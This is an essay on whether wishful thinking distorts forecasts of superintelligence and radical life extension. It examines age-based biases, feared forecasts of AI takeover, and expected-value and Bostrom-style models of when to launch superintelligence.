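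Outside technology, the effect can look very large. In surveys from American presidential elections between 1952 and 1980, Donald Granberg and Edward Brent found that people who expected their preferred candidate to win outnumbered those who expected a loss by about four to one. Wishing can't be the whole explanation, since voters mostly talk to people who agree with them. Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey came closer to isolating the effect of wishing in 2012 with American football fans. Fans were much more likely than neutral spectators to predict a win for their own team, even when a correct prediction paid $50 instead of $5.

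Laboratory results are more mixed. When Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl pooled the experiments in 2007, they found clear evidence of wishful thinking when people guessed what would turn up in simple card games, but little when experimenters asked for a probability. If the same is true of forecasts about superintelligence and life extension, wishful thinking is more likely to affect a forecaster who names a date than one who gives a probability.

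Even if wishful thinking multiplied a forecaster's odds by four, which would be a huge bias, a stated probability of 50% (odds of one to one) would correct to 20% (odds of one to four). De Grey's forecast would then imply a 20% chance of escape velocity by 2036, which would still be remarkable. Anyone who thinks the true probability is below 1% needs reasons from biology, because wishful thinking could not plausibly explain so large a difference.

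In 2018 the psychologist Uri Lifshin and colleagues reported that reminding people of their own death increased support for indefinite life extension among those with little belief in an afterlife. But people can support the research without expecting it to work, and the method has a poor record. In a project published in 2022, 21 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants in total repeated a classic experiment on whether thoughts of death make people defend their own culture, and found no effect. There is no solid evidence yet that people who fear death more predict earlier dates for indefinite life extension.

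### Just in time for the forecaster

A better-known test compares the predicted dates with the forecasters' ages. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted uploading, and compared their dates with the years in which they would turn 70. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the two matched in every case. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly recounts this and proposes a law that most favourable predictions about technology fall just within the forecaster's own lifetime. He named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

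Maes never wrote up the talk or kept the data, so nobody can now check how many people she included or how close the matches were.

Kelly did his own count of singularity predictions and found that half of the forecasters expected it before they would turn 100. That is a much weaker result. A hundred is a generous lifespan, and many forecasters have said "twenty years". A 45-year-old who says this is predicting a date well before their hundredth birthday, even if they never considered their own death. Kelly also suggests an explanation unrelated to hope. People find it hard to picture the world after they are gone, so they tend to describe futures they could live to see.

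The strict version of the law is easier to test because it implies that older forecasters should predict shorter waits. If everyone predicted the year of their own death, a 40-year-old would predict a wait of about 40 years and a 70-year-old about 15, and the correlation between age and waiting time would be close to −1. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 for predictions of human-level AI, so age accounts for about 0.03% of the variation.

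Kaj Sotala, who built the database with Armstrong, used a different method. He compared the predicted date with the forecaster's expected year of death for the 37 predictions he could use. *AI timeline predictions* reports that only six of the 37, or 16%, fell within five years of it on either side. If the dates had been scattered evenly over sixty years, about the same share would have landed in that window by chance.

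With only 37 predictions, a measured correlation near zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.34 to 0.31. A mild tendency is therefore still possible, but a strong one of the kind Maes described is not, at least for human-level AI.

AI Impacts notes that the supposed reason for the law, that people would like to avoid dying, doesn't apply to human-level AI, which doesn't in itself save anyone's life. Uploading or the singularity might, so the law could still hold for them. The reason applies even more directly to longevity escape velocity. The table compares the dates given by Kurzweil and de Grey with the average years left to American men of the same age at 2023 death rates.

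| Forecast | Age at the time | Average years left | Years until the predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 53 | 27 | 10 |
| Kurzweil, 2016 | 68 | 16 | 13 |
| De Grey, 2021 | 58 | 23 | 15 |
| Kurzweil, 2026 | 78 | 10 | 6 |

All four predicted dates fall within the life expectancy of the man who gave them, but only two fit the law by the five-year standard, and both are Kurzweil's. His 2001 forecast fell 17 years short of his life expectancy, which counts against the idea that he works backwards from his own death. His predicted date has since moved about two decades later without ever passing his life expectancy. That is suspicious, but someone who always thought the breakthrough was about ten years off would have produced much the same record. Forecasts from two men can't establish a law in any case. A proper test would need dozens of forecasters of different ages, and it would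 be cheap to do.

### Wanting it without expecting it

Giulio Prisco, an Italian transhumanist, accepts much of the charge of wish-fulfilment without embarrassment. He considers transhumanism "essentially a religious movement", which he admits is a minority view among transhumanists. In *The Marxist and Christian Roots of Transhumanism*, Prisco (2015) defends wishful thinking because it keeps people swimming in rough water when they can hardly see the shore, though he adds that they still have to swim. He says that he and like-minded transhumanists make plans, and that critics mistake these for predictions.

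Hope probably helps people finish difficult projects. Farrell recalls the sociologist Max Weber's theory that the Calvinists' fear of damnation drove the hard work that built up the first capital for modern industry, and wonders whether the quest for eternal life did something similar for AI. But a belief that helps people persist with a project is a poor guide to whether they should start it. Plans also contain predictions. In his review of Jones's book, Prisco explains that when transhumanists say they "will" do something, they mean they want to and are confident they can. The second part is a forecast, and critics may fairly ask what that confidence is based on.

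Prisco is also a good counterexample to a crude version of the charge, that wanting something makes people expect it soon. He badly wants uploading, but agrees with Jones that it is very unlikely to come in time for anyone now alive. He finds Jones's predictions more plausible than Kurzweil's, and advises his fellow transhumanists to find ways of coping with the wait. Olshansky is another counterexample, since he wants more research on slowing ageing but scoffs at escape velocity. A critic might answer that Prisco has only shifted his hopes to a distant future in which science can bring back the dead. Evidence is unlikely ever to undermine that hope, but the hope is not a dated forecast.

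### Expecting it without wanting it

The harder problem for the critics is that many people who forecast superintelligence dread it, so their forecasts are hard to explain as wish-fulfilment. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Geoffrey Hinton said there that superintelligence is closer than people expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control, as Forbes Australia reported. In 2023 Hinton had told the New York Times that he used to think such machines were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that a part of him now regretted his life's work.

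These forecasts could still be wrong, since frightened people make mistakes too, but they undermine the first premise. A longing for paradise can't explain why both Kurzweil and Christiano expect powerful AI so soon. Kurzweil looks forward to machines that can do everything a person can, and has long given 2029 as the date. Christiano dreads what may follow, and thinks there may be a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year.

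One reply from critics is that the hopeful and the fearful didn't form their views independently. Farrell describes a single community around San Francisco that worked out both the hopes and the fears years before the present systems existed, partly from science fiction. Eliezer Yudkowsky started out fairly optimistic and grew steadily more pessimistic, while his belief in superintelligence stayed the same. This is a good reason not to count the two groups' agreement as two separate pieces of evidence. The argument is less convincing about Hinton, who spent decades building neural networks and changed his mind late, after seeing what they could do.

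Another reply is that warnings of catastrophe help AI companies attract investors, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Farrell says that ambition and alarm together let companies like OpenAI and Anthropic claim to be both shaping a better future and warding off a worse one. This is a fair reason for caution about company statements, but it applies less to Christiano, who runs a safety research group, and Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Warnings can also cost companies money, because they encourage governments to regulate.

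Critics also say that predicting doom is flattering. Someone who believes that the next three years will decide humanity's fate, and that only a few people understand this, has a very important part to play. The story often contains a hidden reward too. Berliner Gazette's *Artificial Revelations Between Enchantment and Enhancement* observes that tales of the end of the world usually promise rebirth. Yudkowsky's version likewise predicts a glorious future if people get AI right and extinction if they get it wrong.

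Some people's cheerful forecasts may show a wish for paradise, their gloomy ones a wish for importance, and their dull ones a wish to seem sensible. But if critics use all three explanations at once, no forecast could count against the charge of wish-fulfilment. The philosopher Karl Popper had this complaint about the psychologist Alfred Adler, who could use feelings of inferiority to explain both a man who pushed a child into the water and a man who jumped in to save the child.

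Critics can make the charge of wish-fulfilment testable again by saying which motive they mean and how it should affect forecasts. If people predict doom because it helps AI companies make money, those with shares in the companies should sound more alarmed than equally informed people without them. If people predict doom because it makes them look important, the forecasts they sign should be more dramatic than their anonymous ones.

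Experiments have not settled whether fear makes people underestimate or overestimate the chance of a bad outcome. In a study published in 2024, Jan Engelmann and colleagues found that volunteers were worse at recognising patterns that meant an electric shock might follow than patterns that didn't, especially when the patterns were ambiguous. This suggests that frightened people lean towards comforting beliefs, in which case the forecast of someone who dreads superintelligence but still expects it deserves slightly more weight. In Joachim Vosgerau's 2010 experiments, however, people overestimated the likelihood of both good and bad outcomes in which they had a stake, apparently because they mistook their own excitement for a sign that the event was likely. If he is right, Kurzweil's and Christiano's forecasts both need discounting, because both men have strong feelings about the subject.

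Forecasts of life extension have no such counterexample. Some writers fear the social effects of very long lives, but hardly any of them also predict that a cure for ageing is a few years away. Nearly everyone who gives an early date would welcome the cure and be saved by it. The charge of wish-fulfilment is therefore much stronger against Kurzweil's date of 2032 than against Christiano's estimate of one in three.

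### Sceptics have wishes too

Sceptics also have something to lose. A radical forecast may threaten their profession, their savings plans or their expectations of how their children will live, and a scientist who takes it seriously risks looking foolish in front of colleagues. De Grey accuses most of humanity of being in a "pro-aging trance". He thinks people once accepted ageing because they could do nothing about it, and now defend it because giving up that acceptance would hurt. He is probably partly right, but it is also convenient for him to believe this about everyone who disagrees with him.

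Becker gives an example from his own life. Early in 2020 he saw a graph projecting that the United States would have hundreds of thousands of Covid cases by the end of March. He looked for a mistake and couldn't find one, but the projection still seemed too unlikely to be true because he had a strong sense that life would continue as usual. He went on with his day, and a few weeks later the projection turned out to be right.

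Temperament may matter as well. When a reader suggested that Jones was a transhumanist without knowing it, Jones joked that he was "much too much of a miserable git". Gloomy people may underrate good news as reliably as cheerful people overrate it. But Jones's gloom doesn't refute his physics, any more than Kurzweil's grief for his father refutes Kurzweil's forecasts.

The most hostile reply to Becker makes the mistake of treating an opponent's bias as evidence about the forecasts. In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) says that ideology has blinded Becker and that he projects his own faults onto his opponents. Becker had dismissed some writers as the "kept futurists" of Silicon Valley, and Ćirković points out that a foundation grant supported Becker's own book. Both men may be right about each other, but neither accusation has any bearing on when superintelligence will arrive.

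Ćirković also argues that Becker contradicts himself by calling superintelligence an impossible fantasy while demanding strict regulation of the companies trying to build it. But the two positions are consistent, because people can do a lot of damage in pursuit of something impossible. Farrell says that Rudolf II squandered his realm's money on alchemy, and his subjects would have had good reason to restrain him even if they were sure that he would never find the philosopher's stone.

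Becker's certainty deserves as much skepticism as Kurzweil's. In the Hendrix interview, in April 2025, he said flatly that people who expected AI to match humans within about four years were wrong. His reasons are more useful than his confidence because other people can test them. One was that the brain is vastly more complicated than any computer, so if intelligence requires something with a brain's power, human-level AI must be a long way off. The mathematics that AI produced in 2026 is evidence against that requirement, at least for one of the hardest kinds of intellectual work, because the systems that produced it are not much like brains. This objection holds regardless of what Becker hoped was true.

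### Separating the motive from the argument

Survey organisers could measure wishful thinking fairly easily by asking each expert how welcome an event would be as well as how likely it is. Ecken and colleagues propose a procedure that uses such answers to estimate how far desirability bias has affected a panel's results. If the experts who most want a treatment for ageing also gave it the earliest dates, and others with the same training did not, that would be evidence of wish-fulfilment.

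AI Impacts suggests a similar check for AI: whether people who think human-level AI will be good for society also expect it sooner. The result would be hard to interpret. Someone who expects superintelligence in two years sees less time to prepare than someone who expects it in 2080, and so has more reason to be afraid. Early forecasts could therefore go together with fear even if wishful thinking were also making the forecasts earlier. Surveying the same people every year would help, because it would show whether their forecasts or their feelings changed first.

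Forecasters seem like dreamers partly because of who chooses to speak. A commenter under *AI timeline predictions* points out that people are more likely to make a public prediction about AI if they think it is close. This would make public predictions unrepresentative even if no forecaster's hopes had influenced their estimate.

The best evidence of whether a forecaster is wishful is how they respond to unwelcome news. Hinton moved his date in a direction that made him unhappy. Someone who wants a cure for ageing and moves to a later date after a failed trial, before the deadline forces the change, is responding to evidence. Sceptics can pass the same test by moving to an earlier date when a machine does something they had said it couldn't. The test works best if both sides say in advance what would change their minds, because a known result is easy to explain away.

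Austad bet Olshansky that someone alive in 2000 would reach 150 in good mental health. Each put $150 into a fund that will go to the winner's descendants in 2150. Both men want people to live longer and healthier lives, so their wishes can't explain their disagreement.

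## Should uncertain radical futures guide decisions now?

Austad and Olshansky each staked only $150, so neither loses much by being wrong. Other decisions that depend on radical forecasts risk far more. A government might pay for research on ageing instead of new hospitals, or let a company build a dangerous AI system because it could cure diseases. People have to make such choices before anyone knows which forecasts are right, and philosophers disagree about how much weight to give an unproven future.

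### From "if" to "then"

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticises a common way of arguing about future technology. A writer starts with something that might become possible, then argues that one of its consequences demands attention now. Readers end up preparing for a remote possibility as though someone had forecast it.

One of his examples is a passage from a 1999 US government brochure on nanotechnology, which runs to three sentences:

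1. The writer asks readers to consider the claim that "nanobiology" will let people live longer, healthier lives. So far this is only a claim.
2. "Longer average lifetimes will mean more people on Earth." This is true if birth rates stay the same, but the writer has stopped mentioning that the longer lifetimes are only a claim.
3. "But how many more people can the Earth sustain?" Anyone who tries to answer has already accepted that the longer lives are coming.

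An honest version would ask how likely nanobiology is to lengthen lives, and by how much, before asking where to put everybody.

Other arguments of this kind demand action. Nordmann accepts that if doctors could stop ageing, it would be fair to ask whether refusing someone the treatment was as bad as murder. The shortened version of the argument makes anyone who doubts that research will end ageing soon complicit in murder. But doubting that a drug can exist is different from withholding a working one and letting a patient die. Nordmann doesn't quote anyone who accuses doubters of this. He cites Aubrey de Grey, who said he saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing, which is reasonable if the treatment works.

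Nordmann also thinks such talk wastes ethical attention, which he calls a scarce resource. While ethicists discussed machines that people might one day control by thought, surgeons were already putting electrodes into patients' brains to relieve tremors and severe depression. Nordmann thought these implants, which can change a person's mood at the flick of a switch, deserved the attention more. According to Richard Jones's post *Against nanoethics*, he also wanted historians and statisticians to examine Kurzweil's claims about exponential growth, and scientists to distinguish publicly between what is physically possible and technically feasible.

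Nordmann's own list of far-fetched topics has had mixed results since 2007. Nobody has built the molecular factories that were supposed to bring global abundance, but he also listed the privacy of brain data, which Colorado added to its privacy law in 2024. He criticised Nick Bostrom for writing in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption. Nordmann read this as a leap from "we can't rule it out" to "it is as likely as not", which would be a bad inference. Bostrom's warning still looks sensible, and ethicists who ignored advanced AI on Nordmann's advice would have been badly unprepared for it.

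### Roache's reply and Grunwald's alternative

In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that if ethicists avoided speculative scenarios, scientists would have to choose what to work on without ethical guidance. Avoiding such scenarios would also, she argued, exclude some of the most important work in ethics, because a terrible enough outcome is worth preparing for even if it is very unlikely. She added that desirability bias would distort any rule to discuss only likely futures. She concluded that concern about speculation is a distraction, and that ethicists should work on whatever does the most good.

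Roache is right that low probability alone is a poor reason to ignore something. Most people insure their homes against fire, although most homes never burn down. But her own test also depends on probabilities, since nobody can tell which work does the most good without some idea of how likely each outcome is. So someone still has to argue for the "if", as Nordmann wanted.

Imagining a technology can be useful even if the technology never arrives. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, give the example of artificial placentas, which can't yet replace pregnancy. Imagining how doctors might use them to coerce pregnant women exposes the existing problem of treating a woman and her fetus as opponents. Johnson and Romanis ask writers not to present the technology as inevitable. An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School is stricter,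 arguing that the more writers have to guess about a technology, the less they should recommend in practice. By that rule, we could use a story about people who live for 1,000 years to test our ideas about why death is bad, but a government couldn't use it to decide where to set the pension age.

The German philosopher Armin Grunwald responds to both sides of this dispute. Ethical advice about new technology depends on assumptions about the future, so he wants ethicists to examine the knowledge behind them. His method, vision assessment, separates what people know from what they assume and what they value. In Kurzweil's forecast for 2032, for example, the falling price of computing is a measurement, the switch to simulated trials is a guess, and the worth of a longer life is a value judgement. Separating these lets critics concentrate on the guess. Nordmann also recommends vision assessment.

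### When a tiny probability decides everything

The usual way to compare a likely small benefit with an unlikely huge one is expected value, the size of each benefit multiplied by its probability. Suppose a foundation has $100 million to spend. A stop-smoking programme would reliably give people 50,000 extra years of life in total. Research on ageing will probably achieve nothing, but its advocates see a one in 10,000 chance that the money would bring a cure for ageing forward by a year. That would save about 40 million people, and suppose each of them gained 30 years. The expected gain is

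40 million × 30 years × 1/10,000 = 120,000 years

The research wins easily, even with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If the potential benefit were larger, an even smaller chance would be enough. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom recalls Bostrom's 2013 argument that lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Haggstrom was already "extremely uneasy" in 2016 at the thought of politicians taking this literally.

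Nobody has measured the one in 10,000 probability. At one in 100,000, the research would be worth 12,000 years, far less than the smoking programme, and the foundation could not realistically collect evidence that would distinguish the two probabilities. The one in 10,000 figure is also probably too high, because people with low estimates don't apply for the money. If the foundation gives the advocates a one in five chance of being right, and otherwise considers the research hopeless, the research's expected gain falls to 24,000 years, less than half that of the smoking programme.

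The answer changes again if a $5 million study could show whether the advocates are right, because the foundation could then spend the remaining $95 million on the better option.

| Plan | Years gained if advocates are right | Years gained if they are wrong | Expected years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking programme | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Ageing research | 120,000 | 0 | 24,000 |
| Study first, then choose | 114,000 | 47,500 | 60,800 |

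Studying first is the best plan, although ageing research alone was the worst. The study's result can change the decision, and it arrives while most of the money is still unspent. A real study would be less conclusive. If a drug lengthened the lives of old dogs, for example, the foundation would become only somewhat more confident that it works in people.

### Bostrom's case for launching superintelligence

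People may not be able to undo the launch of a superintelligent system. In his 2026 working paper, Bostrom compares it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The condition is ordinary mortality, which kills about 170,000 people a day. His simplest model asks whether a launch would lengthen the average remaining life of people now alive. They have about 40 years left without superintelligence and, on his calculation, 1,400 years if it ends ageing. If x is the risk that the launch kills everyone, it lengthens life on average when

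(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%. Sorting the inputs as Grunwald suggests shows where the number comes from.

| Input | Kind of input |
|---|---|
| People have 40 years left on average | Measured, then rounded |
| A death rate of 0.07% a year gives 1,400 years of life | Arithmetic |
| Superintelligence gives everyone that death rate | Forecast |
| The launch may kill everyone | Forecast, tested from 1% to 99% |
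| Safety research lowers that risk every year | Forecast, tested from 0% to 99% a year |
| Only people alive now count | Value judgement |
| Distant years of life count as much as the next one | Value judgement, relaxed in later models |

Bostrom tests the speed of safety research and the level of risk across almost their whole ranges. He tests the medical forecast much less, although he shows that the 97% figure falls to 33% if people gain only 20 years of life.

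Bostrom also doesn't assign a probability to superintelligence ending ageing. The next table adds one and assumes that if ageing continues, survivors live their usual 40 more years. The last column applies his middle discount rate, which gives a year of life 3% less weight for each year people wait for it.

| Chance that superintelligence ends ageing | Highest risk worth taking, all years equal | Highest risk worth taking, 3% discount |
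|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 44% |
| 50% | 94% | 28% |
| 10% | 77% | 7% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.8% |

If all years count equally, the potential gain in years of life is so large that even a 10% chance of achieving it would justify a 77% risk of killing everyone. With the discount on future years, the same chance justifies only a 7% risk. The argument for launching can therefore hold despite either doubts about the medicine or a preference for the near future, but the two together make it very weak.

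Bostrom also assumes that the death rate falls immediately at launch, although he notes elsewhere that new medicines need long trials and then time to spread. This assumption matters less. If the treatment took ten years to reach everyone, the 97% would fall to 96% and the 44% to 31%.

Most of the paper is about how long to wait. Researchers can use the time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. If the risk starts at p and shrinks at a continuous rate r, the best wait in years is

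t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after launch, here 1/40 and 1/1,400. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the best wait is 9.4 years. If people would live another 60 years after the launch instead of 1,400, the wait grows to 19.5 years. If they gained no extra life, m₀ would equal m₁ and launching would never be worth any risk.

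Bostrom also considers benefits other than longer life. If superintelligence doubled the quality of life without extending it, the best wait before launch would be nearly 16 years. So there would still be a case for launching without an end to ageing, but it would be much less urgent and would depend on a forecast about the quality of life.

Medicine could also end ageing without superintelligence, which would remove much of the reason to take the risk. Bostrom says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI. Anyone who believes Kurzweil's date of 2032 therefore has a good reason to want superintelligence later, unless the treatment depends on superintelligence. A commenter on Bostrom's paper complained that he never estimates how likely such a medical advance is. Bostrom agreed that progress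 in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but said it has been slow so far.

Other critics object to the values in the model. Haggstrom says it leaves out future generations and much of what living people care about, including whether humanity continues. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble. He also accuses Bostrom of arguing for speed while leaving himself room to deny that he recommends it. Bostrom does write that the analysis doesn't imply any particular policy, and he told his commenters that he wouldn't defend its moral stance as the correct one. Philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't hold, so this is a fair defence of the mathematics. It is a weaker defence of the surgery comparison, because readers will remember the comparison longer than the caveats.

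The comparison is also flawed because a heart patient's odds come from thousands of earlier operations, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence before. Commenters added that the outcome could be worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. The model doesn't include such outcomes, which would be far worse over a life of 1,400 years.

Haggstrom agrees with the medical forecast that the prospects for radical life extension would be excellent once people had a superintelligence that shared their goals. The forecast may be right, but he and Bostrom mainly debate what should follow from it, which is the habit Nordmann complained about.

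### When the "if" is legitimate

A conditional argument is a sound basis for a decision when its author keeps the condition explicit and gives evidence of how likely it is. The author should also work out the best decision if the condition is false. Bostrom mostly keeps his condition explicit, but he gives little evidence that superintelligence would end ageing. He partly tests his conclusion without that assumption by considering a gain of only 20 years, but all his waiting times assume that a successful launch brings the full 1,400 years.

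Some good decisions make sense only if a particular condition holds. Searching the sky for dangerous asteroids, for example, would waste money if none could hit the Earth. Astronomers have good evidence that some can, because they use craters and asteroid counts to estimate how often impacts occur. A decision that depends entirely on ageing ending by 2032 would need similarly good evidence, which nobody has.

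Other decisions need much less evidence because they would be useful even if the forecasts are wrong. The TAME trial of metformin could help patients even if nobody ever lives to 150. Requiring AI companies to report how much of their research AI does would help governments plan even if superintelligence is fifty years away, and a government could repeal the rule if it proved useless. By contrast, a smoker who keeps smoking because Kurzweil expects a cure for ageing in 2032 will already have damaged their health if the cure doesn't come.
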